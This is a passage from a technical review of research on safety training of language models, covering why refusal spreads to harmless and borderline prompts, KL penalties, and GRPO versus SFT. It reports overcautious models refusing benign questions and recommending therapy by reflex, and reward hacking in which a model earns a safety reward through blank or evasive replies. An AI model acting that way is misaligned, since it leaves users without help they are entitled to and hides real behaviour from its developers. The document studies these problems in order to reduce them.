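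The model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing the chosen word. Out of 50 test prompts per word, compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal" and from 80% to 70% for "drug". The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, amounts to three prompts. For these four words, compliance held up when the stock refusal was paired with a different word. The exception was "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word Kim and Kim chose, and to 36% when they chose "money" itself, so most of that drop did not depend on choosing "money".

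The stock opening seems to make models refuse more safe prompts. Models trained with it answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% for models trained without it, though their averages on six capability benchmarks were similar (54.1% with it and 53.3% without).

### Learning dynamics

In the toy model, it is easy to see why borderline prompts suffer more than ordinary ones, since they share more weights with harmful prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured something similar in real language models. They started from a standard formula for how one training step on prompt x, with response y, changes the model's log-probabilities on a different prompt x′:

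Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's raw output scores on x, so it gives the direction and strength of the training push. A converts changes in raw scores on x′ into changes in log-probability. K, the neural tangent kernel, consists of inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on x′ and on x, taken with respect to all the weights. When the outputs on both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large and training on x also changes the outputs on x′. K is near zero if they depend on separate weights, and the outputs on x′ then barely change.

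In the toy model, the kernel is an inner product that counts the weights two prompts share. A harmful prompt shares three weights with another harmful prompt, two with a borderline prompt and one with an ordinary prompt. Every step that raises the harmful logit by 3 therefore raises the borderline logit by 2 and the ordinary logit by 1.

K is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Lu and colleagues approximated it. They considered only the first token of the response, which largely settles whether the model refuses, and averaged over 25 prompts of each kind. The kernel between harmful and borderline prompts was high from the start of safety training and stayed high, so fine-tuning on refusals did not separate the two kinds of prompt. However, the measure records the overall size of K and not its direction. A high value means that training on one prompt strongly affects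 the other, but not necessarily that it makes the model more likely to refuse.

Direct measurements of refusal fill part of that gap. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. At successive points in training, they added up the probability that the model gave to a fixed list of refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry". This total can reveal a growing tendency to refuse before any refusal appears in the model's responses. In the early and middle parts of the run, it reached about 10% for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. It also rose sharply in a larger check with 300 everyday prompts.

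All this happened with 20 ordinary examples for every harmful one. The model presumably first learned a general tendency to refuse, which the ordinary examples then counteracted. Training on harmful prompts alone includes no ordinary examples to counteract it.

Lu and colleagues then tested this explanation by adding a stage before the usual fine-tuning. The stage pushed apart the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts, which also lowered the kernel between them. After identical safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of OR-Bench's borderline prompts, compared with 34% without the extra stage, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. The gain on XSTest was also large, but the extra stage had used XSTest's own prompts. The extra stage also changed the model in other ways, including slightly worsening its ordinary responses, so the experiment doesn't perfectly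 isolate the kernel's effect. Still, it is the best causal evidence that similarity between internal representations drives over-refusal of borderline prompts.

The version that answered only 34% of the OR-Bench prompts still scored 71% on MMLU. Lu and colleagues graded MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so a tendency to refuse can barely affect the result.

### Shared circuits

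The shared machinery is easier to examine in much smaller networks. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying the first or the last symbol of a string. The network had to infer from four examples which task applied. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout training, while others started with mostly one task and gradually shifted to an equal mix.

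Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to produce a refusal token on one task, while including the other task in 10% of the training sequences. Networks that had originally learned both tasks together often refused the other task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while those that had learned the tasks in sequence rarely did.

The difference came from how the networks performed the tasks. In those trained on an even mixture, both tasks relied on the attention block of the second layer, and disabling that block cut accuracy to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other. In the networks that learned one task first, disabling the same block cut accuracy to 2.06% on copying the first symbol but left it at 99.1% on copying the last. Bruijns and colleagues traced the new refusals and found that fine-tuning had built them from the components that already performed the refused task,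 so when both tasks used the same component, training the network to refuse one made it refuse both.

Copying symbols is very different from judging intent, and only 22 of the 100 networks trained on the even mixture learned both tasks well enough to be included. But the experiment shows what the toy model only assumes, that two networks can perform equally well before refusal training, receive the same refusal data, and end up with very different rates of over-refusal because of how they organise what they learned earlier.

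### Training on a single topic

If refusals spread by resemblance alone, training a model to refuse on one narrow topic should mostly affect that topic. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of narrow training in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts, instructed the model to refuse them, and fine-tuned it on the resulting refusals without any safe prompts.

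After training on propaganda requests, the model's refusals of harmful political prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. These safe prompts are harmless questions that contain alarming words, and most have nothing to do with politics. The results come from a single run, but repeating similar runs with different random seeds moved the XSTest figure by up to 8 points, far too little to explain the 72-point rise.

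In this run, the average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the training prompts covered only politics. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that this improvement can't be separated from the over-refusal, since a model that refuses almost anything alarming will do well on any test made of harmful prompts. A developer who looked only at the safety scores would conclude that the model had learned a general concept of harm from a narrow set of examples.

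Other kinds of narrow training data can also have broad effects. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues note in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026).

Mixing other data in with the refusals reduces over-refusal only gradually. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 examples and varied the share of safety data. With only safety data, the model wrongly refused 97% of safe XSTest prompts. It refused 86% when the share was 50%, and 74% when it was 10%. It still refused 63% with no safety data, so a good part of the over-refusal must have come from the model or from how Liu and colleagues measured it.

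### What may differ under reinforcement learning

All the experiments so far used SFT or other supervised training, whereas this recipe uses reinforcement learning. The learning-dynamics formula suggests that the way refusal spreads should carry over, because only G depends on the training method. Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning changes the strength and direction of each step's push on the harmful prompts, but at any given moment the kernel that passes the push on to other prompts is the same. A KL penalty on harmful prompts also enters through G, so it can weaken the push but can't make it specific to harmful intent.

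The push may stop sooner, though, because GRPO's reward signal vanishes once every response in a group is safe. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability of a safe response and G is now the size of the group. With groups of eight, the chance is 99% when the model refuses half the time and about 8% when it refuses 99% of the time. SFT has no such cut-off, because its loss keeps falling as the model more closely matches the exact wording of the example refusals.

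If training in the toy model stops when refusals on harmful prompts reach 99%, it adds 6 to the refusal logit instead of 10. Refusals on ordinary prompts then rise to 7% instead of 22%, but refusals on borderline prompts still reach 73%.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the two methods on the uncensored Llama 3 model. Both runs used the same harmful prompts with Alpaca as the safe data. The reinforcement learning run used PPO, a rule-based reward for harmless responses and a KL penalty. The table gives refusal rates.

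| Prompt set | Kind of prompt | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 0% | 95.75% | 0% |
| Koala | Mostly ordinary | 5% | 57.22% | 6.67% |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | Borderline | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | Borderline | 16.83% | 99.85% | 98.48% |

After SFT, the model refused nearly all of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, it refused none of them, and ordinary chat prompts were almost unaffected. Reinforcement learning still taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and the success rate of one set of these fell from 84.55% to 0.30%. But it gave almost no protection on the hardest borderline prompts. The comparison can't show whether ordinary prompts were spared because of the penalty, the model's own samples or the way each method used the Alpaca data. It also can't show what would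 have happened with no safe prompts in the mix.

*Rethinking GRPO* also reports better results from reinforcement learning, this time on borderline prompts. It compares GRPO on a mixture of harmful and benign prompts with SFT on short, templated refusals. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods left similar rates of harmful responses on the HarmBench safety test, 27.7% and 24.4%, but the GRPO model refused 2% of XSTest's safe prompts and the SFT model refused 37.6%. Across the four models tested, however, those that became safer under GRPO also refused more safe prompts. Qwen3-4B's harmful responses fell only from 38.2% to 32.6%, and its XSTest refusals stayed at 0.8%. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's harmful responses fell from 52.3% to 18.8%, and its XSTest refusals rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. Some of GRPO's low over-refusal may simply reflect runs in which the model hadn't learned to refuse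 much.

The same doubt applies to a remark in *CHASE* (2026), which describes a pipeline that alternates GRPO with SFT. It reports that benign examples were unnecessary for preventing over-refusal during GRPO but critical during SFT. It also reports that the GRPO stage produced only sporadic refusals on disguised harmful prompts, which the SFT stage was meant to make consistent, so there was less refusal to spread to safe prompts during GRPO.

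Behaviour can spread under reinforcement learning when the reward continues to reinforce it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe final answer. The same run included harmless prompts, on which they rewarded helpfulness. The safety of the final answers levelled off early, but the reasoning on harmful prompts kept getting more harmful. The reasoning on harmless prompts also became more harmful, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. A style of reasoning spread here, rather than refusal, but it did so despite both the KL penalty and the reward for answering harmless prompts well.

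## What happened when models were trained this way?

There seems to be no published experiment that follows this recipe exactly and then measures refusals on ordinary and borderline prompts, but three come close. Anthropic trained its 2022 models with a KL penalty but included helpfulness prompts. The Qwen team used only harmful prompts but describes no penalty. An early run of a method called TARS used only harmful prompts and probably had a penalty, but the evidence on safe prompts is limited to one printed example and a general remark.

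### Anthropic's over-cautious models

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of human judgements. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help with everyday tasks and picked the better of two responses. For the harmlessness set, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A preference model trained on both sets supplied the reward for PPO.

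The reward included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Bai and colleagues thought this had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The penalty was indeed small, usually below 0.1, because the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats. On the preference model's scale, a gap of 0.1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response only about 52.5% of the time.

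Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, they would recommend therapy or other professional help if a user expressed any displeasure. This isn't quite a refusal, but optimisation can favour it for the same reason, since one stock reply is safe almost everywhere and takes no skill to produce.

Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They scored a 52-billion-parameter model on new prompts of both kinds as it trained. Its harmlessness scores rose to the top end of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the normal range. They thought this was natural, because a reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a harmful prompt. The model only has to recognise that the request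 is harmful, which is easier than learning to be useful.

The way they collected data made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, so the preference model could learn from these conversations what to avoid, but almost never what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. They planned to collect new comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the best response. In the meantime, they raised the share of helpfulness prompts in training, which partly solved the problem. They don't report refusal rates from before and after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

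This history is suggestive, but it doesn't test harmful-only training. The exaggerated replies appeared even though training included helpfulness prompts, a protection that harmful-only training would lack. But the preference model may have directly rewarded cautious replies to sensitive questions. In that case, the reward would explain the exaggerated replies without any behaviour spreading from harmful prompts to safe ones.

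### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has the most detailed numbers on harmful-only reinforcement learning. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B on its filtered WildJailbreak prompts under two rewards. One, the guard-only reward, was the safe-or-not score described earlier, and it also gave 0 to responses that the classifier labelled "controversial". The team warned that a model trained with this reward could learn to refuse every query.

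The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score, h, from a preference model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

- if the reasoning or the response is unsafe, the reward is the lower of −10 and h;
- if the response is a refusal, the reward is the lower of −5 and h;
- otherwise, the reward is h.

A refusal can therefore never score above −5, even when the prompt is harmful. To score well, the model has to respond safely without refusing, for example by discussing the risks or suggesting a legal alternative.

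The team tested the models on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. A model can learn to exploit the classifier that rewards it, so the team judged safety with two other models, the WildGuard classifier and the much larger Qwen3-235B. WildGuard also identified the refusals. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Mode and reward | Refusal rate | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA |
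|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 12.9 | 47.5 | 64.7 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 96.6 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 5.3 | 86.5 | 98.1 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 6.5 | 43.8 | 59.0 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 95.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
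| Thinking, hybrid | 6.2 | 83.4 | 97.4 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing 96.6% of the test prompts. The developer wants the model to refuse harmful prompts, which made up about nine in ten of the test set, so this figure is not an over-refusal rate.

The team doesn't report refusals of the benign prompts separately, but the refusal rate implies a minimum if it covers all 2,210 prompts. Refusing every harmful prompt and no benign ones would give a rate of 90.5%. To reach 96.6%, the non-thinking model must have refused at least 134 of the 210 benign prompts, or about 64%. The same calculation for the thinking mode gives at least 103, or about 49%. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal.

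All of these benign prompts imitate jailbreaks, so they are borderline. The best evidence on ordinary prompts comes from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which GPT-4.1 compares the model's responses with those of a baseline model. The guard-only model's win rate fell from 9.5% to 8.5% without thinking and from 13.7% to 11.7% with thinking. These drops are far smaller than the refusal rate on the borderline prompts would suggest. If the model had refused 95% of the Arena-Hard requests, its win rate would have fallen below 1%. The drops are about what one would expect if it refused 11% and 15% of the requests and answered the rest as well as before. Worse answers or noise could also explain the drops, and the report gives no margins of error.

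The experiment is much less informative about the KL penalty. The team trained with group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, and did not report a KL penalty or coefficient, so the results don't show that a penalty failed. But a small one probably wouldn't have changed much. Even at β = 0.04, always refusing a prompt that the reference refuses 12.9% of the time adds a penalty of only about 0.08, compared with a reward of 1 for a safe response.

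### The harmful-only run in TARS

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* introduced TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which teaches a small model to reason about whether a request is safe. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on examples of reasoning and then trained it with GRPO, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 in the final recipe. That recipe mixes in safe prompts, but some early runs used only harmful ones. The paper doesn't separately report the coefficient for those runs.

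The safety reward came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores a text between 0 and 1 for each of several kinds of harm. A final answer got the full reward of 1 if its highest score was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, except that it had to be in the right format. According to the paper, a model asked about making a Molotov cocktail could score well by apologizing, giving a blank response or remarking that cocktails are sweet.

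In the harmful-only run, the reward quickly levelled off near its maximum and the responses became much shorter, whereas responses tend to get longer as models improve in mathematics training. The paper calls the result reward hacking, meaning the model scored highly without learning what the developer intended. It also reports that the model refused harmless and ambiguous prompts, but gives no refusal rate for this run.

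The printed example is an XSTest question about how to shoot a goal in football. The model's reasoning raises the possibility that it might be explaining how to injure another player. It also considers that the user may just want to improve, and later that the question may be about a video game, but concludes that instructions would be risky even then. The model declines to explain but invites the user to ask about football rules and techniques. A model trained on equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts answers the same question.

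In later work on this problem, two of the researchers, Kim and Kumar, describe reasoning as often a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already settled on. The football example fits that description well, because the model's reasoning includes two innocent explanations and neither changes the result. They argue that training models to reason with reinforcement learning reduces over-refusal but doesn't remove this underlying weakness.

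The final response in this example is a refusal, but it contains no "I can't" or "I'm sorry", so a search for stock phrases would probably count it as an answer. The prompt is also borderline, because it contains the alarming word "shoot". For ordinary prompts, the paper offers only a general remark about harmless requests, so the run can't show how far refusal spread beyond prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Still, if the coefficient was 0.001 here too, this is the most direct evidence that a small KL penalty on harmful prompts doesn't prevent refusals on borderline ones.

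### Why stable maths scores are weak evidence

The Qwen team concluded that the guard-only reward had no noticeable effect on objective benchmarks. That is roughly true, particularly in non-thinking mode, where the score on AIME, a set of competition math problems, rose from 19.1% to 19.5%. But the guard-only model, which refused almost everything in the safety test, also beat the hybrid model in both modes on AIME and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, so a developer who compared only those scores would choose the model that over-refuses.

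Maths problems, like the questions in MMLU, look almost nothing like harmful requests, so training a model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to make it refuse maths problems. The score also counts only correct final answers, so it doesn't measure lecturing, evasiveness or needless advice to see a therapist.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* uses SFT on short, templated refusals as a baseline for four reasoning models. It reports how often each model refuses XSTest's safe prompts and how accurate it is on four reasoning benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

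| Model | XSTest safe prompts refused | AIME 2024 | Average of four reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 → 32.0 | 67.5 → 68.3 | 74.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4 → 37.6 | 74.2 → 74.6 | 76.1 → 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2 → 43.6 | 49.6 → 47.5 | 69.2 → 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4 → 50.0 | 47.5 → 40.0 | 67.7 → 62.9 |

Over-refusal and worse reasoning can each occur without the other. After this training, Qwen3-8B refused more than a third of XSTest's safe prompts, but its average reasoning score rose. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost almost five points, but over-refusal doesn't explain such losses very well. SafeChain, a different fine-tuning method, lowered the same model's average to 64.1% with an XSTest refusal rate of only 1.6%.

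The training data came from *ThinkSafe* (2026), which combines refusals with benign reasoning examples, so these results don't come from training on harmful prompts alone. The benign examples may well have helped keep the reasoning scores stable, but they didn't prevent large increases in over-refusal on borderline prompts.

Stable maths scores rule out the most extreme failure, in which a model refuses every prompt. Xue and colleagues' model came close to this after SFT, refusing nearly all of GSM8K and 99.1% of a set of database programming questions, up from 0.8%. Any ordinary benchmark would have shown that failure. Their reinforcement learning run would have passed such a benchmark because it refused only 2.1% of the database questions, even though it refused nearly all of OR-Bench's hard prompts.

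Bai and colleagues found that human feedback training improved their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models on standard language tests that included no worked examples. They also asked crowdworkers to compare the models' helpfulness in conversation. Measuring both is useful because a model that sends every unhappy user to a therapist could do well on the language tests, but people talking to it would quickly notice the habit.

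### Cases with little damage

Training on harmful prompts alone doesn't always cause widespread refusal. Among reinforcement learning runs, the hybrid version of the Qwen experiment is the clearest example of this. With thinking off, the refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3% and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 9.5% to 10.7%. With thinking on, the refusal rate barely changed and the win rate rose from 13.7% to 16.6%. The training data contained no ordinary requests, so the Arena-Hard gains are good evidence that training didn't harm the model's responses to them.

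The evidence on borderline prompts is weaker. The model refused 5.3% of all 2,210 test prompts, or about 117, but this total doesn't separate harmful prompts from benign ones. If most of the refused prompts were harmful, the model hardly ever over-refused, but if all were benign, it refused more than half of the benign prompts.

Safety also declined somewhat. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the non-thinking hybrid model's responses as unsafe, compared with 0.3% for the guard-only model. WildGuard classified only 1.9% of the hybrid model's responses as unsafe, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. This disagreement is probably hard to avoid, because responses that engage with a harmful request are harder to assess than flat refusals. The hybrid model also lost 4.7 points on GPQA in thinking mode.

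In a less obvious case, TARS began with SFT on about 3,600 examples, all of them responses to harmful prompts. After this stage, the model refused noticeably fewer of XSTest's safe prompts and resisted attacks slightly better. The example responses came from DeepSeek-R1 and weren't all refusals. One responds to a request about the best way to beat up someone bigger and stronger by discussing how to handle such a conflict. The researchers also kept this stage short and used a low learning rate, which may have limited any damage.

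In both cases, the training taught the model to respond to harmful prompts in ways other than refusing. The narrow political training by López-Ávila and colleagues also used SFT on harmful prompts alone, but with refusals as the responses, and XSTest refusals rose steeply. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models, prompts and amounts of training all differ. The Qwen experiment is much closer to one, because both versions used the same model and the same source of prompts. Only the version that rewarded refusals became a model that refused. Training on harmful prompts seems to do most of its damage when refusing is the easiest way to earn the reward.

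A run can also do little damage because the model learns little. *Rethinking GRPO* describes a preliminary study of plain GRPO on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, using harmful prompts and a reward of 0 or 1. In about half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe, so the reward gave the model nothing to learn from. Only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread probability over more responses, still affect the update in such groups, and neither favours safety. On difficult prompts, the models kept responding unsafely and their unsafe responses became more varied, which the paper attributes to the entropy bonus. The study doesn't report refusals of safe prompts, but a low over-refusal rate after such a run wouldn't show that the training had worked, because the model might still be complying with harmful requests too.

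### The missing test of the KL coefficient

None of these experiments isolates the effect of β. That would require reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone at several values of β, including zero, and measuring refusal rates separately for ordinary and borderline prompts. No published study appears to have done this.

Comparing existing studies is a poor way to tell whether a large KL coefficient (β) helps. *Rethinking GRPO* set β to 1 in its base GRPO objective, a thousand times the value in TARS, and its 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still came to refuse about a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts after plain GRPO. But the same objective gave equal weight to an entropy bonus, which pulls the policy away from the reference. The training data also included benign prompts, and the two studies used different models and rewards.

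The same KL coefficient β can have different effects across groups of responses because GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation. A reward gap of 1 between a safe and an unsafe response becomes 2 when half the responses are safe, and about 3 when seven out of eight are. So as refusals rise above half of a mixed group, the reward counts for more against a fixed KL penalty.

A useful test would also have to compare models that refuse the same number of harmful prompts, since a high β can stop a model from learning to refuse. If, among such models, those trained with a higher β refused fewer borderline prompts, that would be evidence that the penalty helps keep models from refusing them.

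## Does on-policy training protect other behaviour without the penalty?

Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than SFT does, even without a KL penalty. The likely reason is on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses sampled from its current policy instead of from a fixed dataset. Many safety pipelines use both on-policy sampling and the penalty, so developers can easily credit the penalty for preserving a model's behaviour on ordinary requests when the sampling was responsible.

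### Forgetting with no penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor*, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They measured forgetting in the language models as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new skill and forgetting. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest when the model was trained on maths, where even small gains came with large losses.

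The researchers then looked for a predictor of the forgetting. To run hundreds of experiments with little compute, they used a small image classifier that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, so that many solutions were equally correct. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The best predictor was the forward KL between the original and trained models, measured only on the digits. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse KL and between 34% and 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

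This is probably the best argument for a KL penalty on harmful prompts. The penalty doesn't measure divergence on safe prompts, but if divergence on the training task predicts damage elsewhere, limiting that divergence should also limit the damage.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had any advantage beyond its small divergence. For the digit task, they calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original model, and used them for SFT. The resulting model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. They also found that SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. SFT can therefore cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if it uses the right examples.

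### Why a model's own samples keep it close

SFT pushes the model towards whatever responses the dataset contains, including ones the model would never have written, while reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model already produces.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove this as a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. Each update is equivalent to two steps. The first discards the current policy's failed responses, which leaves the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the current policy among all those that always succeed. The second moves the policy towards that distribution. Under the theorem's conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-successful policy closest to the starting model.

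For refusals, that endpoint is the filtered model described earlier. In theory, a vanishingly small KL penalty leads to the same result on the training prompts as no penalty. If the starting model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, the filtered model is 1.6 nats away from it. SFT on one fixed refusal that has a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model would end 13.8 nats away if the model learned it perfectly.

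Real training may not reach this endpoint. The proof assumes a family of policies with a convenient geometry, which the paper acknowledges neural networks generally lack. The analysis by Sinha, Elango and Liu also suggests that ordinary gradient steps favour the refusal that is already most common, which would make the final policy narrower than the filtered model.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it pushes the model away from failed responses. To see which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One used the model's own samples but ignored the failures, and it behaved like GRPO. The other learned from good and bad examples written by other models, and it behaved like SFT, so the difference that mattered was the source of the responses.

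### Switching the penalty off

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following formatting instructions (IFEval), MMLU, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the gain on that task and the average drop across the other two tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety tests. The table shows the results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

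| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

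These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues repeated them with β = 0, the trade-off between gain and drop stayed about the same for every model and task, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval. They conclude that the penalty is not the main reason for the small drops.

The exception matters here because learning to follow formatting instructions changes how a model responds to a wide range of requests, so it resembles learning to refuse more than learning arithmetic does. IFEval was also the only task on which REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, caused noticeable forgetting. The drop was 7.7 points for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen, with no drop on the other two tasks.

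AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with GPT-4's, provides the most relevant result for ordinary requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6%. Depending on the training task, its win rate was between 0% and 23.5% after SFT and between 41.2% and 43.1% after GRPO.

The samples also have to come from a recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct responses that the model had generated before training, and the model still forgot a great deal. Generating new responses at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting.

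Their results give less support to the idea that divergence predicts forgetting. Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU with its own earlier responses made it diverge less than training it with another model's responses (39.3 against 48.4), but it forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an SFT run and an on-policy run drifted almost exactly the same distance from the starting model, but the SFT run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the on-policy run retained 95%.

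So the argument for a penalty on harmful prompts is weaker than the image classifier results suggested. Reducing divergence on those prompts may reduce damage elsewhere, but two models that have diverged equally can have very different amounts of damage.

### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

On-policy training can make a model forget even when the training task never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles, maths and programming without a KL penalty, and tracked the success rate on each test problem. They measured how far each problem's success rate rose from its starting level to its peak, and how far it had fallen from that peak by the end. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, the average rise was 28.2 points and the average fall was 17.5, leaving a net improvement of 10.7. The share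 of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell from 77.3% to 68.8%.

The loss occurs partly because GRPO gives no training signal on problems the model always solves, so updates from other problems can gradually undo what the model learned. If the model stops producing a solution altogether, there is nothing left to reward, and the ability may never return.

Shen and colleagues got better results with replay, which means storing successful responses and mixing a little SFT on them into later updates. On the same maths task, the loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5 and the net improvement rose to 17.6.

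Shen and colleagues also tried KL penalties with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On maths, both held back learning and still allowed more forgetting than replay did. On programming, the starting model could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of this ability, but the model learned much less. They explain that a fixed reference can only protect what it could already do. Training on maths collapsed at high learning rates, and the penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

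That limitation matters less for safe prompts, where the developer wants to keep the reference's behaviour. The penalty's interference with learning matters more, since a penalty that preserves old behaviour by blocking new behaviour would also block refusals of harmful requests. Replay in its original form would not help much either, because when every training prompt is harmful, the stored successes are mostly refusals, and rehearsing them would reinforce refusing. Replay could protect answers to safe prompts only if the store included such answers.

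### Why refusal is a harder case

Learning to refuse can require a much larger change than getting better at maths. If a model's success rate on a maths problem rises from 50% to 70%, and we treat "right" and "wrong" as the only two responses, the forward KL is about 0.09 nats. In the earlier example, where a model goes from refusing a harmful prompt 20% of the time to refusing it 99.98% of the time, the forward KL is about 6.4 nats. On-policy training can avoid needless changes in wording, but it can't avoid this larger change, because the model has to stop doing what it used to do most of the time.

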